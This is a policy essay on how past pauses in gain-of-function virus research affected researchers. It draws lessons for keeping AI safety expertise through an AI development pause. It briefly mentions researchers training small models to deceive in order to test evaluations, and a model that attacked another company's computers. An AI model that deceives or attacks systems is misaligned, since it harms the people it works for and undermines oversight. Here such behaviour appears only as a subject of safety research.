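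The pause affected very few people. CRS, the research service of the US Congress, reported that the NIH institute for infectious diseases had sent letters to at least 14 institutions, covering 18 grants or contracts. The institute had issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 financial year. NIH's director, Francis Collins, later put the number of affected projects at 21, of which 10 received exemptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

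Most of those exemptions came quickly. CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014) reported that NIH let five MERS studies and two flu studies resume in mid-December 2014, after two months. Presumably, the other three exemptions took longer and 11 projects never got one. The health department ended its pause in December 2017, and in 2018 it reviewed two of the frozen projects and approved both with changes. Those two teams had waited more than three years. It is unclear what happened to the other nine projects.

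### How protective research got caught

All five MERS studies used mice. Ordinary mice don't fall ill with MERS, so researchers may have to adapt the virus to mice before testing a vaccine or drug in them. Because mice are mammals, the adapted virus could count as more harmful to mammals even if it had become no more dangerous to people. Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, thought it was reasonable to end the moratorium for coronaviruses because nobody was trying to make MERS or SARS more contagious in humans. Matthew Frieman of the University of Maryland got a waiver for mouse experiments the day after experts met to discuss the pause, according to NPR's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014). Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory had done some of the ferret experiments, did not get a waiver.

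Some officials also seem to have applied the pause more broadly than its wording required. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* exempted tests on naturally occurring viruses unless researchers expected the tests to make the viruses more dangerous. Yet GBH's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reports that Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, received an order to stop projects that included monitoring circulating flu viruses.

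The head of a funding agency could grant the waiver only if the research was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. Epstein stresses "urgently", because necessary research that could wait did not qualify. A team making a vaccine during an outbreak might meet that test, but it would be harder for a team preparing for an outbreak ten years away. Most alignment research is long-term preparation of this kind.

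The government fixed part of the problem in 2017. Its new guidance applied only to pathogens likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill, which left out viruses that were dangerous only to mice. It also exempted surveillance and vaccine production, including the fast-growing virus strains that manufacturers need. The government's scientific advisers had said these activities would usually need no extra review, but they wanted officials to review any study that created a sufficiently dangerous pathogen, whatever its purpose. An outright exemption gives vaccine researchers more certainty, but it also lets someone create a dangerous virus without review as long as they are making a vaccine.

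### Careers and publications

Most of the evidence about how the bans affected researchers comes from what they said at the time. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had government approval for more H5N1 experiments when the pause began, and told NPR (2014) that continued pauses would slow improvements in vaccines and antiviral drugs. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher, was surprised by the pause but more willing to go along with it. He stopped his experiments, applied for waivers, and told NPR in an interview carried by WFDD that he would accept new rules "if that's what it takes to continue the research". Both men chose to wait, but they were senior scientists with large laboratories and other projects.

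Counting publications could give a better measure, but only after a long delay. *Development of high-yield influenza A virus vaccine viruses* (Ping, 2015) reported experiments on faster-growing vaccine strains and noted that they had all ended before the pause began. The paper came out during the pause, so someone counting flu papers in 2015 would have included it and might have concluded that research was going well. If experiments take about a year to reach print, a pause from late 2014 to late 2017 would reduce publications mainly between 2016 and 2018.

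After the pause, according to Epstein, the health department reviewed only four projects under its new rules between 2017 and 2024, including the two that had been frozen. It funded only the less risky parts of the third and rejected the fourth. Researchers may have given up such experiments or redesigned them to avoid review. But in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create pathogens of the kind the rules covered. Epstein thinks either they misunderstood the definition or most of the research was escaping review. We therefore can't infer from the number of reviews how many researchers had left.

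### The restrictions of 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The definition, as quoted by the University of Maine, covered any infectious agent or toxin that research might make more harmful or more transmissible, whereas the earlier halt had named three kinds of virus. NIH (2025) ended its support for such research in "countries of concern" and suspended its support elsewhere until the government had a new policy.

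Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute listed projects the ban might cover, then removed the ones they judged harmless. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list for suspension, according to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

The health campaigners at Treatment Action Group counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them for research on tuberculosis. NIH had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause a sudden pandemic. Some of the other suspended projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses directly, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a translation of a report in *Science*.

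The U.S. government missed its 2025 deadline for the replacement policy, as Reason (2025) reported, and published it in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen resistant to drugs or changing which species it can infect. The government won't fund an experiment that has a substantial risk of producing one of them and could seriously harm society. If such an outcome is merely possible, an independent board has to review the project first, normally within 90 days. A 30-day review is available only for a declared emergency or for research critical to national security.

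Medical countermeasures such as vaccines remain legal under the policy, but they get no automatic exemption. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh their benefits against the possible harm. A researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous results could lose federal funding for up to five years. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that researchers often can't predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it. A young scientist choosing between two subjects might sensibly pick the one without that risk to their funding.

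Epstein had already answered a similar complaint about earlier rules by saying that officials have to judge an experiment by what they reasonably expect from it, because waiting for the result would defeat the purpose. But Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thought the new policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

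NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until the agency had rules for applying the policy. Researchers could not be sure when that would be, because one part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue their rules (mid-November 2026) and another gives them 180 (mid-January 2027). In October, NIH revived a network that studies emerging diseases, as SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reported. The network's scientists have their jobs back, but NIH barred them from looking for new viruses in wild animals, so they can no longer practise one of the skills the network needs.

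The American Society for Microbiology warned in July 2025 that the suspensions threatened to drive researchers out of their fields. That prediction will be hard to test because NIH also terminated more than 2,500 grants for other reasons between March and June 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*. A microbiologist who left that year could have been reacting to either the suspensions or the terminations.

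### Rules that name a technique

These bans also covered protective research because it uses some of the same techniques as the research they were meant to stop. A biologist may breed drug-resistant tuberculosis bacteria to find out how a drug fails, and someone planning an attack could do the same to make the drug useless. Inspectors who see only the technique can't tell the two apart.

AI safety researchers face the same difficulty. To find out whether an evaluation can detect deception, they may train a small model to deceive. A law against training models to deceive would stop them, and a law against making models better at hacking would stop a team that trains one to test a company's defences. The 2017 guidance on pathogens was narrower because whether it applied depended on how dangerous the finished pathogen would be to people. An AI rule could similarly apply only above a certain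 level of capability, so researchers could train weak models to misbehave without asking permission.

How soon stopped projects can resume matters as well as how a ban is worded. The seven studies that resumed in December 2014 lost two months, a delay that would affect few careers. The tuberculosis researchers had already lost about a year when the new policy came out, and it did not let them resume. If an AI law stops 40 safety projects by mistake and a board can review two a month, the last team will wait 20 months.

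### Whether people waited or left

Except for the halt of 1974, these bans lasted much longer than researchers had reason to expect.

| Halt | Expected end | Actual length |
|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | A conference early in 1975 | About 7 months |
| H5N1 transmission experiments, 2012 | After 60 days | About a year |
| Influenza, SARS and MERS experiments, 2014 | A new policy within about a year, according to Labroots' *Studies on Potential Pandemic Pathogens Put on Pause* | 3 years and 2 months |
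| "Dangerous gain-of-function" research, 2025 | A new policy, due the same year | Over a year, with the rules for ending it due between November 2026 and January 2027 |

The 2012 halt lasted six times as long as planned, and the 2014 pause lasted about three times as long. If a six-month AI pause overran in the same proportions, it would last between 18 months and three years. Two cases are far too few for a forecast, but AI staff who knew this history would have good reason to doubt an official end date.

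The clearest figures on people leaving come from a laboratory that was not under a ban. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze nearly all federal research money at Harvard University in a dispute over antisemitism on campus. The cancer researcher Joan Brugge could no longer guarantee some salaries and lost seven of her 18 staff, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The government restored her grant in September, after only five months. Her research was legal throughout and nobody doubted its value, but her staff could not be certain of their pay.

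This is one laboratory, and some of the seven might have left anyway, but it suggests that a team can lose more people to a short interruption in pay than to a longer ban on a few experiments, provided those under the ban have other funded work. Baric and Kawaoka could turn to other projects in 2014. An alignment researcher who kept a salary but lost access to chips would be worse off than they were, but better off than Brugge's staff.

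The biggest gap in the evidence is about junior researchers. A postdoctoral researcher on a two-year contract can't wait three years for permission to resume an experiment, as a professor can, and has to find something else to do. Reporters mostly interviewed the heads of laboratories, and Collins counted projects rather than people, so the number of students and technicians who left virology during the 2014 pause is unknown.

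## Ways to keep people and knowledge through a slowdown

A junior researcher whose experiments become illegal needs a salary and, soon afterwards, something to practise on. A government or company planning an AI restriction can provide both, and it can record what its experts know in case they leave anyway. These measures differ greatly in cost, so planners need to know which losses do the most damage.

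### Which losses matter most

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 safety experts are working when a pause begins, 30 per cent leave each year, and those who stay lose 20 per cent of their skill each year. After two years, 490 people remain with 64 per cent of their original skill, equivalent to about 314 of the original experts. If only 10 per cent leave and skill fades by 5 per cent each year, 810 people remain with about 90 per cent of their skill, equivalent to about 731 experts.

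Suppose that 1,000 capability researchers also move into safety work on the first day, and that each counts as half an expert. If they leave and forget at the same low rates, the total after two years is 1,097, slightly more than at the start.

| Change to the first case | Equivalent number of experts after two years |
|---|---|
| None | 314 |
| Skill fades by 5% a year instead of 20% | 442 |
| 1,000 redirected researchers join at the start | 470 |
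| 10% leave each year instead of 30% | 518 |
| Fewer departures and less fading | 731 |
| All three changes | 1,097 |

Cutting departures adds the most experts in this example, partly because the example cuts them by 20 percentage points and fading by only 15. Cutting the departure rate by one point adds about nine experts, and cutting the fading rate by one point adds about eight. A manager should therefore start with whichever is cheaper to reduce.

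The ranking of these changes can depend on how long the pause lasts. Redirection multiplies the total by 1.5 regardless of the pause's length, while the benefit of fewer departures grows every year. In a pause of less than about 19 months, redirection would add more than cutting departures, but only if newcomers are worth half an expert from the first day, which is unlikely. Over five years, cutting departures multiplies the total by 3.5. With none of the three changes, the field would have the equivalent of only 55 experts after five years.

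The example leaves out ordinary recruitment and counts all experts equally. If the most experienced people leave, as when an ambulance company loses its veterans, the loss of expertise is larger than the example shows.

### Retention pay and guaranteed posts

The simplest way to reduce departures is a bonus that employees receive only if they stay for an agreed period. If the 373 safety staff in Olson's count cost as much as Anthropic's average employee, their pay totals about $480 million a year. A bonus of a quarter of that would cost about $120 million, less than 1 per cent of what Anthropic alone earned in the third quarter of 2026. Companies would have to pay it in cash, because a pause could reduce the value of their shares. They should tie it to the end of the restriction instead of a calendar date. If a pause planned for six months lasted eighteen, a bonus due after six would give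 people no reason to stay for the rest.

Buffett (2013) reported in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons* that young scientists at Livermore, the American weapons laboratory, could earn several times as much in private companies. The laboratory also moved its best scientists into management, where salaries were higher, so fewer of them were left to train newcomers. It had recently begun to pay more for outstanding science, but it was too early to tell whether this helped. Buffett recommended a separate career path on which scientists could earn as much as managers. The study is a student paper from the US Air War College and relies heavily on interviews with one laboratory official, so it is better evidence that these problems existed than that a separate career path would solve them.

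An employer could promise researchers a job for, say, five years, whatever happens to their current project. This guarantee may be worth more than a bonus to junior researchers, who have fewer savings and shorter contracts. Five hundred such posts would cost £72.5 million a year at £145,000 each, the most that Britain's AI Security Institute pays anyone below its senior leaders. That total is slightly more than the institute's whole budget. A government could make the promise more believable by putting five years' money into a fund at the start, since later governments often cut programmes that depend on annual budgets.

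Neither measure keeps people in practice. In the example above, an employer that cut departures to 10 per cent but gave its staff nothing useful to do would still lose almost half of its expertise over two years.

### Practice on existing models

Most safety staff could keep practising on the models that exist when a pause begins, much as weapons scientists in the Stockpile Stewardship Program study old warheads. Evaluators could search for faults that a colleague has hidden in a model. Security staff could run drills in which a red team tries to steal a model's weights. Alignment researchers could take a model that has attacked another company's computers, find the cause, retrain it and defend the result before a panel of outsiders. These exercises would use computing power that could otherwise earn money, but far less than training a new frontier model.

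People learn less from a system they already know well. Livermore partly avoided this by having its scientists help the intelligence services assess foreign nuclear weapons, so they had to work out together how unfamiliar designs would perform. Buffett thought this was the laboratory's best chance of passing on tacit knowledge. During a national AI pause, evaluators could practise on new foreign models with public weights. In a worldwide pause, rival companies could give each other access to their models, so each team would have unfamiliar ones to examine.

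The work that best keeps researchers in practice may look too much like the work a restriction is meant to stop. In 2004 Congress created the Reliable Replacement Warhead programme to make existing weapons more reliable, and one of its stated benefits was to maintain scientists' skills. When the nuclear weapons agency proposed new designs, politicians worried about the signal this would send and refused to fund them. The government asked for funding again in 2008, partly because the agency's workforce had shrunk by a quarter since 1995, and was refused again. Training a new model from scratch would be equally good practice for an alignment team, but a rival country could reasonably suspect that the real purpose was to raise capabilities. Negotiators could reduce that suspicion by agreeing in advance to allow practice training runs far below the frontier, although skills learned on small models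 may not fully carry over to large ones.

### Exemptions and safety compute floors

An exemption lets safety researchers do work that a restriction would otherwise forbid, but it doesn't give them any chips. It is also slow if officials have to approve each project, as biologists found when they waited for waivers in 2014. A safety compute floor reserves chips in advance, so researchers can use them without applying for each experiment, but it is hard to make sure that a company uses them for safety.

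The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the work they do on their safety chips, so that auditors don't have to decide which experiments are really about safety. By prior agreement, a company could withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers who wanted to keep more secret could appeal to outside auditors, who would see the complete records and make sure any progress on capabilities became public.

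However, the rule could make the research less relevant. Suppose an alignment team wants to stop a model from cheating on programming tasks. The best test would use the company's own training code, but publishing that code would help its rivals, so the team builds a simpler version that it can publish. The method works on the simpler version, but nobody knows whether it would work on the real system. After two years of this, the team might be expert in the public version but out of practice with the system customers use. Letting the company keep more secrets would solve that problem but would also make it easier to hide capability research.

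The AI Futures Project thinks a second method is competitive with publication. Auditors would check that the chips were used for safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using the findings in its frontier models. Regulators would then adjust the floor to reflect that gain. The team could work on its real code in private, but auditors would have to make a judgement that publication was meant to avoid. Auditors could use AI systems to inspect secret code and then wipe the systems' memories, which might make companies more willing to open their records.

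Some capability progress would probably happen either way. In its forecasts, the AI Futures Project assumed that safety research using 25 per cent of a company's chips would help capabilities as much as an extra 5 per cent used for capability research. Since the proposal leaves only 5 per cent for capability research, this would double the effective amount of that research. This assumption suggests why the group recommends a trial with a floor of 5 to 20 per cent before anyone needs to rely on one.

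*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that in 2023 OpenAI voluntarily pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. The White House Accord of 2026 sets no minimum. Anthropic estimated, based on rough labels, that about 6 per cent of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026. At least 73 per cent of its computing budget did not serve paying customers. Even if all of that went to research, the 6 per cent share would be only about 4 to 6 per cent of the total. A 5 per cent floor might therefore change little at Anthropic, while a 25 per cent floor would require a very large increase.

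### A model of safety computing power

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to work out how much a larger safety share would achieve and who should give up the chips. In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, which reduces the monthly risk of losing control of AI. The main version of the model uses this formula:

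knowledge gained per month = 0.0861 × (½ + ½√(s ÷ 5))

Every 0.69 units of knowledge halves the risk at a given level and pace of capability. If 5 per cent of computing power goes to safety, gaining that much knowledge takes about eight months. Quadrupling the share to 20 per cent shortens this only to about five and a half months, because half of the learning needs no dedicated chips and the other half has diminishing returns to computing power.

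Gan took the risk figures from an example by the AI Futures Project, in which development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Raising the safety share from 5 to 14.8 per cent by cutting service to customers reduces that risk to 58 per cent. Doing most of the safety research early reduces it to 51 per cent with the same loss of service, because knowledge gained early makes all later development safer. These percentages follow from the example's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan also ran the model with a starting risk of 25 per cent.

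Whether the extra chips should come from customers or from capability research depends mainly on whether customers can use most of the chips that capability research no longer needs once development is complete. If they can, delaying completion deprives them of a lot, so taking chips from customers now does less harm. If they can't, slowing capability research does less harm. The answer also changes if capability research takes more than about 64 per cent of computing power. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 suggest a higher share, though that figure also includes free users and other internal uses. On those figures, Gan concludes that the chips should come from capability research.

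The model is less useful for deciding how to keep experts, because safety knowledge does not decay in its main version. Gan writes that a set of alternative versions relaxes this assumption, but in those versions knowledge loses value only as AI becomes more capable. In one of them, half of the protection from early knowledge is gone by the end of development, which raises the risk at full speed from 75 to 87 per cent. If capabilities stop improving, no knowledge is lost, even if every safety researcher resigns. The formula includes chips but not people, and it implies that a company with no chips devoted to safety would keep learning at half its usual rate.

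In a rough calculation, a year of safety research at the 5 per cent share produces 1.03 units of knowledge and cuts the monthly risk by 64 per cent. If that knowledge then faded by 20 per cent a year (an invented figure) during a two-year halt with no safety research, about 0.66 units would remain, cutting the risk by only 48 per cent. The monthly risk when development resumed would be 45 per cent higher than if nothing had faded. Real knowledge would fade less evenly, since published findings last longer than the skill of applying them.

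A plan in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) has the same weakness. A company would begin with a learning period, devoting all its computing power to safety, and then develop AI along the path it would otherwise have followed. Because computing power keeps growing, a company that started a year late could do the research it originally planned with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use many of the rest for more safety work. If safety research is as productive as the example implies, the version that deprives customers of the least service has a learning period of 7.5 months, and they lose about 4 per cent of five years' services. It keeps both the risk and the delay within set limits, but Gan acknowledges that this becomes harder to guarantee if early knowledge loses its value.

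Gan's results also support spending money on auditors who can recognise capability gains in safety research. In a test with 13 versions of the model, a regulator had to choose the shares without knowing which version was correct. When customers paid for the extra safety research, even the best fixed choice could leave the risk up to 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed choice would have. Knowing whether safety research also advanced capabilities would have closed that gap, while knowing whether safety research was unproductive would not have reduced it at all.

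### Embedded evaluators and public institutes

Embedded evaluators preserve some of a company's knowledge outside the company. If the company later dismissed half of its alignment team, the evaluators would still know how its systems worked. The evaluators Amodei invited into Anthropic began work only recently, so nobody yet knows how much they learn. The AI Futures Project suggests that governments and companies choose auditors and negotiate their access before any restriction begins. This would also give the auditors time to learn the systems while training continued.

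Evaluators would need to start well before a complete halt, because afterward there would be few training runs to observe. An evaluator who arrived a month before the halt might know the company's documents but not how its engineers deal with a run that goes wrong. If the access is voluntary, the company can also withdraw it.

A public institute can offer longer careers and doesn't have to make a profit. Britain's institute costs up to £660,000 a year per technical employee, including all its other expenses but not most of the public computing power it can use. This has paid for a strong team of evaluators and red-teamers. The main weakness of public institutes is political interference, as the troubles of the American centre show. An institute with a fixed five-year budget and a director whom ministers can't easily dismiss would give experts more security than one that depends on each new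 administration.

A government could combine the two by placing its own evaluators in companies for a year or two and then bringing them back to train colleagues.

### Experts who can be recalled

Some people will leave whatever they are offered. Their employer can put them on a reserve list, stay in touch and pay them a little to return when needed. Livermore did something like this by keeping retired weapons scientists on its payroll. Even counting these retirees, by late 2012 it had fewer than 20 people with experience of a nuclear test, according to Buffett. Twenty years after the last US test, almost no one else there could say from experience how a real test differed from a simulation.

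A reserve could be cheap. In the first case of the example above, 510 of the 1,000 experts had left after two years. Suppose that 200 of them had joined a reserve, spent 20 days a year working on current models at $2,000 a day, and returned with half their original skill. The reserve would cost $8 million a year, and their return would raise the total expertise from the equivalent of 314 experts to 414.

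The practice days are essential because former weapons workers' knowledge of warheads went out of date, and AI systems change much faster than warheads. Reservists would also need current security clearance, which has taken nine to eighteen months to obtain for American nuclear weapons work.

The main weakness is that reservists have other jobs. Someone who had joined a rival company might not be free to return, or might have a financial interest in the decision to resume development. Many employers would also want the same people back at once. If three companies and a public institute each counted on the same 50 experts, most of these employers would not get the staff they had planned for. A single national list would avoid the double counting, but whoever held it would have to guard it well, because a secret project could use it to choose whom to recruit.

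### Interviews and what they miss

By 2012, Livermore had been interviewing retiring scientists for about ten years, asking, for example, why they had chosen one approach over another. It stored the answers in a database with old plans and records. When Buffett asked senior managers whether the younger generation might lack some of this knowledge, they replied that the interviews "covered it all". Buffett thought the interviews at best filled gaps in the written record.

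The IAEA's *Guide to Knowledge Management Strategies and Approaches in Nuclear Energy Organizations* helps explain the disagreement. Besides explicit and tacit knowledge, it describes implicit knowledge, which people could write down but haven't. For example, an AI evaluator may know that one test gives false results unless someone restarts the server first, and a good interviewer can learn that in five minutes. The same evaluator may also sense that a model's answers are too neat to be honest, without being able to say why. The IAEA counts the ability to recognise illogical information as tacit, and says that a newcomer may need years beside an experienced colleague to acquire such skills.

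Filming experts at work can help capture their tacit knowledge. Slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, recommend it alongside exit interviews and mentoring. An alignment researcher could talk through a confusing result while recording their screen, and newcomers could then try the same problem before watching the expert's solution. If 100 experts each spent three days on this, it would take 300 working days, slightly more than one person works in a year. The recordings would be well worth making before a pause.

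Recordings only cover the questions that people thought to ask, though. The experts of 2026 don't know what a model of 2030 will do, so they can't explain how they would investigate it. A newcomer who learns only from documents also has nobody to notice and correct mistakes. According to the IAEA, some countries that were once excellent at building large nuclear plants lost many of the necessary skills when they stopped, and recovering them is often slow and expensive. These countries lost the skills even though they presumably still had a great many drawings.

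### Apprenticeships

Los Alamos set up the Theoretical Institute for Thermonuclear and Nuclear Studies (TITANS) in 1996, four years after the last American nuclear test. The course takes 10 to 15 staff from the laboratory's design and computational physics divisions. They study up to 20 hours a week for three years, according to *Learning the business* (Laird, 2025), an article in the laboratory's magazine.

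The students first find out what they don't know, since nobody arrives with a background in every part of weapons physics. They then learn how the simulation programs work and when to distrust them. Joyce Guzik, one of the course's three deans, wants them to estimate an answer before running the program and to ask afterwards how they know the result is right. In the final year, each student chooses a problem that a weapon has or might develop, writes a thesis on it, and defends it before a panel that can fail them.

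A similar course for AI could have each student predict how a model will behave after retraining, retrain it, and explain any difference to experienced researchers. Students could check their predictions against the real result, which TITANS students can't do because they can't explode a warhead. If 15 students spent half their working week on the course, it would take up the equivalent of seven or eight full-time posts, plus their teachers' time.

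It is hard to judge how well TITANS works, because Laird gives no pass rates and doesn't compare graduates with other staff. Roy Baty, another dean, said the course "is about confidence". That emphasis may be worrying, given how confident weapons designers became during the test moratorium of 1958. An AI course should therefore record how often its students' predictions are correct.

Apprenticeships are also slow. Los Alamos National Laboratory has estimated that training a new weapons engineer takes about 5 to 10 years. Even a three-year course would outlast most proposed AI pauses, so it would be useful mainly in a long moratorium or if companies started it well before a restriction. Until recently, almost all weapons teaching at Los Alamos was face to face, but the lab is now trying out online teaching for TITANS. That could save the experts some time, but it is a poor substitute for sitting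 beside them.

### Archives of models, training records and failures

Apprentices need models to work on, but companies regularly withdraw old ones. *When the Model Retires* (2026) reports that OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but sometimes only two weeks for previews, while Anthropic promises at least 60 days for public models. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined 20,575 papers that used closed models from major providers and found that, by June 2026, 34 per cent included at least one model that its provider had shut down. For 1,348 papers, every closed model used had been shut down, so nobody could repeat those experiments through an official service.

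The losses include historically important systems. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which describes a collection of texts written by AI models, says the original GPT-3 is "probably lost forever". OpenAI may still have a copy, but outsiders can't use it. Anyone can archive models with public weights, so a government could start by archiving those at little expense.

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a small, low-cost step. It also interviews each model before retirement and keeps a report on how the model was developed and used. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise ends if Anthropic shuts down. A long restriction would make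 that more likely. Anthropic could agree now to have a public archive take over the weights and guard them if the company shuts down.

Storing a model is much cheaper than keeping it available. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the cost of public access rises roughly in line with the number of models. The company retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users, and to researchers on request. It has not promised to do the same for later models. During a pause, companies would not need their chips for new models, so they would have less reason to withdraw old ones.

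A model's weights alone would be enough for an evaluator, but an alignment researcher also needs to know how the model came to behave as it does. A useful archive would therefore include the training data and code, copies of the model from different stages of training, and a log of what the engineers changed and why. It would also need software that still ran on the chips in use when researchers returned to the model.

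Failed experiments are worth recording too. Suppose a team tried 20 ways to stop a model from deceiving its users, spending two weeks on each, and only one worked. A successor who read only the paper on the successful method would not know about the other 19, and could spend up to 38 weeks repeating them if the method stopped working on a new model. With a record of each failure, the successor could see which ideas had come close and which were hopeless.

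Getting people to write such records is harder than storing them. The IAEA found that some nuclear organisations built convenient websites for sharing experience, but staff did not always report near misses or look up old ones. AI researchers have even less reason to write about an experiment that produced nothing useful, since doing so rarely helps their careers. A company could have its coding agents draft the record automatically and prompt the researcher only for missing information, such as why the idea had seemed promising.

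Such an archive would be valuable to a thief because it would contain working models and a list of mistakes to avoid. During a short pause, the company would want its staff to use it every day. During a ban meant to last decades, governments might prefer to lock away the training records and let evaluators use only the finished models. This would preserve less of what alignment researchers know.
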